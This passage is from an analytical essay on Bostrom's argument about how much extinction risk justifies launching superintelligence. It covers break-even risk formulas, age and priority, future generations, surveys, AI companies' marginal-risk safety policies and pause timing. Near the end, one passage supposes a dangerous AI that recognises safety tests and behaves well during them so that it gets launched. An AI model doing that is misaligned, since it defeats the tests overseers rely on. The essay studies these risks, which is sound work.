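Such decisions usually come with safeguards, however. Legislatures authorise the activity, regulators publish their reasoning and invite objections, courts can overturn the result, and victims can claim compensation. Regulators also limit the risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as roughly the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public, and 1 in 1,000 as the limit for workers. A one-off deployment risk of 6 percent, the break-even level for ordinary death at today's death rate, is 600 times the yearly limit for the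 public. Compensation and elections would be useless if the launch killed everyone, and no government has authority over the people of other countries, who would face the same danger.

Governments have imposed much larger risks in wartime. More than a tenth of the men who served in Britain's forces in the First World War died, many of them conscripts. Governments defend conscription by pointing to what defeat would bring, which is an argument from background risk. But even a lost war leaves survivors, and people may reasonably accept a risk to themselves that they would reject for humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives an evolutionary reason for this difference: when individuals die separately, others can still have children and the species continues. Everyone on Earth could therefore agree to a 5 percent risk of their own death without agreeing to a 5 percent risk of extinction.

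Delaying AI also affects people who have not agreed to the delay. A patient who refuses surgery leaves other patients free to have it, but a delay in AI applies to everyone, including people who are dying. Many people think killing someone is morally different from failing to save them, and on that view a launch needs consent more than a delay does. But someone who will die during the delay still has a serious complaint, and letting any one person block a launch would mean ignoring it.

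### Old and young

Bostrom acknowledges that no single launch date is best for everyone. Old and sick people are less likely to survive a delay. Poor and unhappy people have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Based on self-interest alone, both groups should want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

Death rates show how large the conflict is. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying within a year, and Bostrom assumes a successful superintelligence would keep everyone at that rate (h′). An 80-year-old in the United States has a chance of roughly 5 percent (h). With safety progress of 10 percent a year (s), the formula (h − h′)/(h + s) gives the 80-year-old a break-even risk of (5 − 0.07)/(5 + 10), or 33 percent.

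The 20-year-old's break-even risk is zero. Success would not lower their death rate this year, so they lose nothing by waiting for a safer system. Even if success eliminated death, their break-even risk would be only 0.7 percent.

| | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying within a year | 0.07% | 5% |
| Break-even risk, longer life only | 0% | 33% |
| Break-even risk, with 3% discounting and life twice as good | 12% | 36% |
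| Largest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | 96% | 99% |

If deployment risk starts at 20 percent, the 80-year-old should want to deploy at once, while the 20-year-old should want to wait more than 20 years. By their early forties, the younger person's yearly chance of dying will have risen to almost 0.3 percent and their break-even risk to about 2 percent, and deployment risk will have fallen to about 2 percent too. The two would almost agree if nobody could ever build a safer system, so they disagree mainly because the younger person has time to wait for one and the older person doesn't. They would also disagree less if success made life much better, because the younger person would then have a reason to want it soon.

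Illness matters even more than age. At any age, a person with a yearly hazard of 50 percent has a break-even risk of 83 percent. This person is in the position of the dying patient in the original analogy, but few people are at any one time.

An average also doesn't show how most people would vote. The median age worldwide is a little over 30. At that age, an American has roughly a 0.15 percent chance of dying within a year, which gives a break-even risk of just under 1 percent. The 6 percent figure for the whole population is much higher because a minority of old and sick people face most of the risk of dying. If everyone voted purely to lengthen their own life, a majority might therefore reject a risk that would raise the average lifespan.

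### Priority for the worst off

Many moral theories are prioritarian, meaning that they give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this shortens the best wait before launch, because the worst off tend to gain most from an early one. Suppose a tenth of the population has a 5 percent yearly chance of dying and everyone else has a 0.3 percent chance, so that the average is close to today's death rate. Giving the first group's interests double weight raises the break-even risk from 6.5 to 9.7 percent. If safety progress cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, deployment would come about four years earlier.

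Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait because they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and their younger populations only partly offset this gap. But poor people gain from an early launch only if its benefits reach them, and Bostrom leaves aside how countries would share those benefits.

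It is also unclear whether old people are worse off than young ones, since they have fewer years left but have already lived longer. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim to more life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, the 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it. If total lifespan is what matters, the worst-off people in rich countries may be those now aged about 80, since younger people will benefit from more decades of medical progress. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour a somewhat earlier launch, at least in rich countries, whether they are identified by remaining years or by total lifespan.

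What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that about seventy years make a full life, has the opposite effect. It makes success much less beneficial, and the people who could still miss out on a full life are the young, whom an early launch might kill. A 20-year-old American can already expect to live about 47 of the 50 years before they turn 70. If later years counted for nothing, even guaranteeing all 50 would justify a risk of only 3/50, or 6 percent, in a now-or-never choice, instead of 96 percent. The limit would be higher if success also made lives better.

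Bostrom rejects the full-cup view, partly because of the study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. Those still alive a year later were even less willing to give up time for better health. The people who would have made decisions for them had underestimated how much the patients valued staying alive.

### Children, parents and the end of the world

Several readers objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom answers that concern for relatives can favor an earlier launch as well as a later one. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he may accept an earlier one for hers. If the 80-year-old and the 20-year-old in the table were related and each cared about the other as much as themselves, both would have a break-even risk of about 20 percent.

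This balance does not extend to people who do not exist yet, such as hoped-for great-grandchildren. Bostrom agreed that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. He described the person-affecting view as part of a more plausible position and said he would not endorse it as the whole truth.

Bostrom's critics doubted that it deserved even so prominent a place. One argued that if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily, practically any politician would call it a catastrophe, although no living person would die sooner. The critic added that earlier generations who followed Bostrom's reasoning would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones and often leave their successors in debt. That shows that people care less about the future than the present,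 but they may still care whether there is a future at all.

### A deal that kills most people

An average can rise even when most people lose. One reader raised this problem by comparing a 97 percent chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 97 percent of people. If 97 percent of people died now and the other 3 percent lived another 1,400 years, the average remaining life would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40.

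The same reader added that about 250 million people would survive the certain killing and could rebuild and have children, whereas the gamble would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should therefore consider the gamble worse than the killing, which is already horrible. Allowing people to wait reduces the problem but does not remove it. If deployment risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, Bostrom's timing model still recommends launching when the risk is 32 percent.

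Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are identical. He also pointed out that the killing would leave people with extremely unequal lives, which many egalitarians would reject even if everyone had the same chance of surviving.

The point about inequality is good. The first deal is horrifying partly because some people get centuries because others die, whereas everyone shares the same fate in the gamble. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing, because launching a system that one believes has a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is a deliberate act. Neither reply addresses the loss of future generations, which is the reader's reason for considering the gamble worse.

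### Future generations

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from these generations. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety first and that speed hardly matters. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, a one-year delay loses a billionth of its value, and a one-percentage-point rise in extinction risk loses as much in expectation as a delay of ten million years.

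In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that on a person-affecting view, people must survive long enough to benefit from advanced technology, so the danger of extinction has to be weighed against the danger of dying of old age. His 2026 paper mainly adds numbers to this trade-off.

The usual objection to *Astronomical Waste* is that it makes living people count for almost nothing. If 10²³ people could live in the supercluster, a one-in-ten-trillion chance of creating them would outweigh the lives of everyone on Earth. One participant in the forum debate called this "a ghastly moral stance" and said he would reject it even if AI were riskier than he believes. Häggström has some sympathy for the argument but now considers it an impractical detour, because AI could kill everyone alive within a few years.

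But nobody has to accept such extreme weights to become much more cautious. Let k be how many times as bad extinction is as the loss to living people alone. On the person-affecting view, k is 1. If future people matter as much in total as everyone now alive, k is 2. Ordinary deaths during a delay still harm only the living, whereas safer deployment protects both groups, so the break-even risk becomes

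d* = (h − h′)/(ks + h).

| How bad extinction is, compared with the loss to living people (k) | Break-even risk, s = 10%, ordinary death at today's rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (person-affecting view) | 6% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 million |

When k is 10, the acceptable risk is below 1 percent, even though the interests of living people still make up a tenth of everything at stake. The objection is therefore strong against the lowest rows of the table, but it does not support returning to the first row.

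The table counts only ordinary death as a background risk. On the impersonal view, the limit on deployment risk depends instead on other extinction risks. With 10 percent safety progress, the earlier estimates of those risks all put the limit below 1 percent. The limit stays above zero even if we care about future generations, because something else could end humanity while we wait.

### What the public accepts

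Most people who answer surveys want AI to develop more slowly. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by the research centre AP-NORC, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities in both main parties thought it was too quick, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a report by Safe AI Campaign, which campaigns for stronger rules, found that almost two-thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast. The Australian respondents worried most about jobs, privacy and crime, so opinions about speed are weak evidence of how much extinction risk people would accept.

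In a survey of 933 Australians reported by Noetel (2026) in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, 80 percent said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent. Most would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

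These answers are far more cautious than the results of Bostrom's models. Nearly 8 percent of people now alive will die over the next ten years, while the delay would reduce the risk by only 4.5 percentage points. If success brought everyone 1,400 years of life, deploying immediately would give living people a longer average life than waiting. In the now-or-never model, 20 extra years of life on top of 40 would justify a 33 percent risk, even if climate change were not solved.

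Respondents' answers do not show whether they care about future generations, dislike gambling with everyone's lives, or doubt that AI would deliver the benefits. Noetel, who helped run the survey, uses it to argue for regulation. People might also answer differently if they were seriously ill or believed they could gain centuries of healthy life. Even so, the survey does not support the idea that the public would consent to risks of 6 or 20 percent.

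Older people do not seem to be in a hurry either. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), based on a survey of 3,543 adults, found older Australians more sceptical of AI than younger ones, although in Bostrom's analysis they have the most to gain from a faster launch. Bostrom expects people's opinions to differ from their interests in this way. Groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life afterwards would be, and an old person may want a slower launch for a grandchild's sake.

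People also have little confidence in those most likely to decide for them. Only 23 percent of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to make AI safe. Labow reports that 39 percent of respondents in the US poll said they could trust neither main party to handle AI well.

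## Does the danger from other AI developers count as background risk?

An AI company may accept that it has no right to risk everyone's lives but still argue that holding back would protect nobody, because its rivals will build dangerous systems anyway. On this view, people should judge the company by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other developers already create.

The argument is strongest for misuse. Suppose a company's model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but anyone can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards. The terrorist could use that model instead, so the company's release adds little danger. The argument is weaker for systems that might escape human control. A rival's dangerous system does not make the company's system less likely to escape, so each new system adds another chance of disaster.

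Holding back could even raise the total risk if a careful company drops out and a careless one reaches superintelligence first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the danger depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and is not a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. He adds that these choices matter even more when many developers can build powerful AI.

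### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary, whatever other companies did.

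However, the promise always had an exception, which grew over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research centre GovAI. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

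Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, made rivals' behaviour central. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, considers it currently impossible to secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

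Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July and still listed as current on 2 December 2026, describes a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve safety while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

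The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, once AI can automate most AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that nobody could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. This would probably require security against theft by most states. Anthropic's own plans for that stage are more modest. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep detailed records of its development work, test alignment systematically and publish reports on the risks. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

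In an appendix, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
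| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the argument from marginal risk is about. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

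These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold.

Anthropic also restricts its own use of the marginal argument. If it judges that the industry is creating a high risk, and continues partly because its share of that risk is small, it must compare its models with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects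 some of the directors. So far, Anthropic has mainly argued that the risk from its models is low in absolute terms.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

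Requiring the public announcement is useful because outsiders can then object. But staying safer than a reckless competitor is a low standard, and the more danger rivals create, the easier it is to argue that one company's weaker safeguards make no meaningful difference.

The clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered the framework out of date for the systems it was building. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the framework's highest danger level for cybersecurity.

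Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the public availability of other models as one of several considerations in deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. The framework does not list this consideration for models that could automate AI research, where the danger includes losing control of the system. This fits the difference between misuse and loss of control. For both kinds of danger, however, Google may accept its security against theft as adequate if it matches that of similar models. If every company did this, they could all end up with the same poor security.

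METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. Many modelled theirs on Anthropic's, so Williams and Freund worry that some will copy Anthropic's weaker commitments but not the new reporting rules that came with them.

### An example with three developers

Suppose that each of three companies independently has an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence powerful enough to kill everyone, and that any such system has only a 10 percent chance of being safe. Whichever company gets there first decides everyone's fate, because a safe superintelligence would prevent later dangerous ones. With n companies, the chance of disaster is

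0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

This gives 72 percent with one company, 86.4 percent with two and 89.28 percent with three. The third company adds less than three percentage points because one of the other two would probably have built a superintelligence anyway.

Each of the three companies can truthfully say this about itself. Their marginal risks add up to less than nine points, yet together they raise the chance of disaster by about 89 points. If they stopped one at a time, the first to stop would lower the risk by 2.88 points, the second by 14.4 and the third by 72. Most of the benefit comes only when the last company stops, so no company can make the world safe by stopping alone.

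The example assumes that the companies succeed or fail independently and that a new competitor does not affect how the others behave. The table shows what happens without each assumption.

| Number of companies | Original example | All reach superintelligence or none does | Third company makes everyone rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 72% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 89.3% | 72% | 94.2% |
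| Added by the third | 2.9 points | 0 points | 7.8 points |

Real companies use similar technology, so if one can build a superintelligence, the others probably can too. In the extreme case, the third company adds no risk to that from the other two, but all three stopping together would still remove a 72 percent risk.

A new competitor may also lead the others to spend less time on safety. In the last column, the third company's arrival halves the chance that any superintelligence is safe, from 10 to 5 percent. This makes the company's marginal risk almost three times as large, so it would miss most of the harm it does if it ignored its effect on rivals.

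Marginal risk is a much weaker excuse for a company when the overall danger is small than when it is large. If three companies each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97 percent, and the third company would add 0.98 percentage points, almost all of its own 1 percent.

It can also make a very dangerous company look helpful. Suppose the third company is more careful than the others, and its superintelligence would have a 50 percent chance of being safe. Its arrival would lower the total risk from 86.4 to 76 percent. Even a 19 percent chance of being safe would lower the total slightly, so a company whose system had an 81 percent chance of killing everyone could correctly claim that the world was safer with it in the race. If its arrival also made its rivals rush as in the table, its system would need a 29 percent chance of being safe to lower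 the total.

### A danger the companies create themselves

The break-even formula treats the yearly hazard as something the decision-maker cannot change. That is reasonable for diseases and asteroids, but AI companies that cite one another as the danger help to create that danger.

Suppose two companies each think the other has a 5 percent yearly chance of launching a system that kills everyone, and that launching a safe system first would prevent this. If safety research lowers deployment risk by 10 percent a year, the break-even risk for each company is 33 percent. In the earlier example, with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from non-AI causes, it was 1 percent.

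The reasoning is also self-reinforcing. Once each company learns that the other would launch at a 33 percent risk, waiting looks more dangerous. If their estimates of the yearly hazard rise to 20 percent, the break-even risk rises to 67 percent, even though only the companies' expectations of each other have changed. An agreement to wait would bring the break-even risk back to about 1 percent for both companies.

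Anthropic partly anticipates this objection by defining marginal risk relative to the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. But several companies acting together, or a government, may be able to avoid a risk that one company cannot. A large developer also influences its rivals through its pace, its lobbying and the safety standards it sets, so it cannot treat everything they do as fixed.

Small risks from separate releases also add up faster when many companies are making releases. Suppose a rule allowed any release with no more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If ten companies each made one release a month and the risks were independent, the total risk could reach about 70 percent within a year without anyone breaking the rule. Each release would add to the background risk against which the next company measured its own release. A company could even split a large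 step that the rule forbade into several smaller releases that it allowed.

The argument can also weaken cooperation, because a company that says it will continue as long as its rivals do gives them a reason to continue. But a conditional promise can help if it also commits the company to stop when the others stop. Anthropic's appendix contains a limited version of such a promise, which can work only if companies can check one another's safety.

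How hard it would be for the companies to cooperate depends on what they believe. In the three-company example, the winner of the race has a 90 percent chance of dying along with everyone else, so a company that understood this would have little reason to win. It would stop if it trusted the others to stop, a situation that game theorists call a stag hunt. A company that thinks its own system is fairly safe, or cares a great deal about winning, may want to carry on even if everyone else stops. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies would need some way to enforce an agreement as well as trust.

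### Was it better to keep the promise?

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but became more positive after studying it. They think the collective action problem is real, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind if it ever had to pause. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks, which they consider the best option.

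The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate the danger. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have had to adopt extremely expensive safeguards or stop development. Under the new policy, it can report a high risk without automatically having to pause, which should make honest reporting easier. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, acknowledges that the biggest change was moving away from the implied promise to pause. He defends this partly by arguing that sufficient regulation looks unlikely.

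Williams and Freund reply that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. They expect much less alarm from a report that admits an unacceptable risk while the company carries on. But if the evidence behind a pause was ambiguous, as Anthropic says its evidence on biological weapons is, outsiders might dismiss the pause as a false alarm while rivals used the time to catch up.

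The default has changed as well. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same. The two policies might lead to the same result when everyone has good information, but the new one favours continuing when nobody knows what rivals are doing, whereas the old one favoured caution.

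These replies are a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, and perhaps of its decision to stay in the race. They do not show that the resulting risk is acceptable, and Anthropic does not claim that they do. It promises to disclose when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

### One company's choice and society's standard

None of the FDA rules described earlier allows a company to sell a more dangerous drug because a competitor already sells one. If a rival's drug is unsafe, the agency can act against the rival. The nearest exception is for products that replace something worse. The FDA has authorised some e-cigarettes partly because smokers who switch completely breathe in fewer toxic chemicals. A careful AI developer makes a similar claim when it says it will keep a reckless one from winning. But the FDA, not the manufacturer, judges whether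 smokers are likely to switch, and it also considers how many young people might take up the product.

A company deciding whether to stay in the race controls only its own actions, so it has good reason to ask what difference those actions would make. It should count their effect on rivals and on the chances of an agreement. A society setting a standard for all developers doesn't have this reason, because it can restrain all of them at once. Suppose a regulator in the three-company example approved any company that added no more than three percentage points to the risk created by the others. All three would pass, and the regulator would have accepted an 89 percent chance of extinction.

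National governments are somewhere in between. If two of the three companies were in one country, its government could stop both and lower the risk from 89 to 72 percent, six times the reduction that either company could achieve alone. The danger from the foreign company would count as background risk for that government only to the extent that it could not persuade the other country to stop as well. A government that cites foreign developers to justify accepting a high risk at home should therefore have to show, as Anthropic would under its own policy, what it has done to restrain them.

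## Does a higher acceptable risk mean that AI should be developed faster?

People who agree that a 10 percent deployment risk is worth taking may still want developers to slow down, because taking longer to build the system might make it safer. An argument for faster development also needs a premise about how speed affects safety.

Suppose a system will be ready in ten years with a deployment risk of 10 percent, but extra investment could make it ready in five. Finishing early would save the roughly 5 percent of people now alive who would otherwise die during those five years. But if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the earlier system would have a risk of about 17 percent, and hurrying would kill more people on average than it saved. If research removes only a twentieth each year, the earlier system would have a risk of about 13 percent, and hurrying would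 be slightly better. All these risks are far below the 97 percent that people could accept in a now-or-never choice, so that limit doesn't help them decide how fast to develop AI.

### The price of a delay

About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 7 million in six weeks, or 0.09 percent of humanity. If we count only the lives of people now alive, a six-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers deployment risk by more than about 0.09 percentage points. A one-year delay has to lower it by more than about 0.76 points. These figures assume that AI would have prevented all of those deaths. The actual loss of life from delay is somewhat smaller, because AI would prevent only some of them, and none if the launch failed.

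Whether safety research can achieve such a reduction depends on how dangerous the system is to begin with.

| Deployment risk before the delay | Share of the risk that six weeks must remove | Share that a year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 76% |
| 5% | 2% | 15% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 4% |

Delay is easier to justify when it is short and the system is dangerous than when it is long and the system is fairly safe. It must also reduce risk by more to be worthwhile if success would greatly improve people's lives and they are impatient for it. With a 3 percent discount rate, the required reduction could reach 0.4 percentage points for a six-week delay and nearly 4 points for a year. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, a six-week delay would need to reduce risk by only about 0.01 points, even if other extinction risks are as high as Ord estimates.

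### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom's case for speed depends on safety research being most productive soon after AGI is built. Before then, researchers must work on weaker systems and do not know which design will matter. Once AGI exists, they can study the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help their research. Bostrom therefore assumes a "safety windfall", a burst of rapid progress that fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

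He calculates the best pause for eight versions of this schedule. In one version, AGI is five years away. If deploying it today would carry a 20 percent risk, the risk would fall as follows.

| Period | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Five years before AGI is ready | 10% | 11.8% |
| First 3.6 months afterwards | 70% | 8.2% |
| Next year | 25% | 6.2% |
| Next five years | 10% | 3.6% |
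| All later years | 2% | falls very slowly |

The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months after AGI is ready, a reduction that would take more than six years at the earlier rate. With the 3 percent discounting and mild caution of his main case, Bostrom finds that the best pause is 3.6 months. The best pause lengthens to 1.3 years if the initial risk is 50 percent, and to three years if the risk is 80 percent.

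Bostrom then lets people shorten the five years of development as well. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The system would launch four years sooner, with a risk of about 10.5 percent instead of 8.2 percent.

Much of the benefit of hurrying comes from impatience and from the high death rate in his model. Suppose instead that people die at today's rate, adjusted for ageing, and care only about living longer. If AGI were available immediately, they should pause for about four and a half years before launching it. If it took five years to build, they should launch it a little over six years from now. Having AGI immediately rather than in five years would raise a living person's chance of surviving to see a successful launch by less than half a percentage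 point.

Hurrying is also dangerous if developers turn out to be unable to pause. In the same example, they would launch at once with a 20 percent risk instead of five years later with a 12 percent risk. The extra eight percentage points are about twice the share of people who would die in those five years.

AI developers may be unable to pause for long enough. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, much shorter than the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in his model. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.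 The signatories warned that the world lacks such tools today. Anyone who wants to go fast now and slow down later has reason to develop these tools first.

### Letting test results decide

In the models so far, people know how risky the system is, but Bostrom also considers a case in which they don't. When AGI becomes available, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test it each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment. People keep working until the test results are good enough, then launch.

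By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass should lower the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure should raise it to 64. The tests are much better at detecting a terrible system than at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

In the version where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. The pause averages under five months if the initial risk was really 1 percent, and over five years if it was 99 percent. In another version, testing slightly raises the risk but shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people no longer delay systems that probably don't need a pause.

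Bostrom's argument for a flexible policy is sound, because a fixed launch date cannot adapt to test results. However, he assumes that a dangerous system is always more likely to fail a test than a safe one. A dangerous system that recognised the tests and behaved well during them could pass repeatedly, and people following his policy would launch it early. He also says that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

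### Would safety improve so quickly?

Bostrom chose the rates of safety progress as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. These rates largely determine his results. Many of the pauses he calculates last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which the assumed rate drops.

The general idea that late research is more productive has some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

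This supports a late pause more than it supports developing AGI quickly. If existing models are already this informative, researchers can make good progress by studying them, and developers who rush past this stage give up more safety than Bostrom's model accounts for.

The burst after AGI might also be small. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that more capable models have faults that are harder to find in a short test, such as problems that emerge only when many agents work together or when a task takes a long time. The forecaster Eli Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, he argues that this would take many years of slower development, even if AI helps with the research.

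Without a burst of progress, there is little reason to hurry towards AGI to study it. The earlier example assumed steady progress of 10 percent a year, today's death rate and a starting risk of 20 percent. The best wait was then about eight years, so having the system ready in five years would not help.

The assumption that progress soon slows also keeps the pauses short. If research continued to cut the risk by 25 percent a year, people who cared only about living longer should wait until the risk had fallen to between 2 and 3 percent.

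### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom also warns that a pause could make things worse. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Regulators might impose rules that create paperwork without reducing the danger. Development could move to less scrupulous companies and countries, or to military projects with less oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly once it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and governments might build oppressive systems to enforce it.

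These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. A government could make one last longer than a single company could, but might exempt its own military. An international agreement with good verification could prevent such exemptions, but if the ban became permanent, development could not continue anywhere. A badly enforced agreement would reward countries that cheat. Bostrom is more favourable to a limited deal, such as the US and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period and letting inspectors verify it.

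Some proposals try to avoid these problems. annawang would stop companies from using a new model internally until they had tested it for a minimum period, but would let them keep training it, partly to prevent a jump in capabilities after the testing period. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes a pause, which could leave people in a worse position when development resumes, from pacing, which means adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle. He complains that nobody has yet settled what pacing would involve.

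Slowing AI development in one country might also slow its rivals. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal them, so weaker American models would slow China's progress too. A slowdown would not hold back a rival that was already close to the lead and could keep advancing on its own.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, but an example shows how they could affect the case for a delay. Suppose a year's pause would lower deployment risk by three percentage points if it went well and raise it by five if it backfired. With a one-in-five chance of backfiring, the pause would lower the risk by 1.4 points on average, more than the 0.76 needed to make it worthwhile for people now alive. With a one-in-three chance, the average reduction would be only 0.3 points, which is too small to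 justify the pause for them.

### Could faster technology lower the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an argument for speed that does not depend on saving people from ordinary death. They assume that each level of technology has its own yearly hazard. The cumulative hazard is then the sum, over all levels, of

yearly hazard at that level × years spent at that level.

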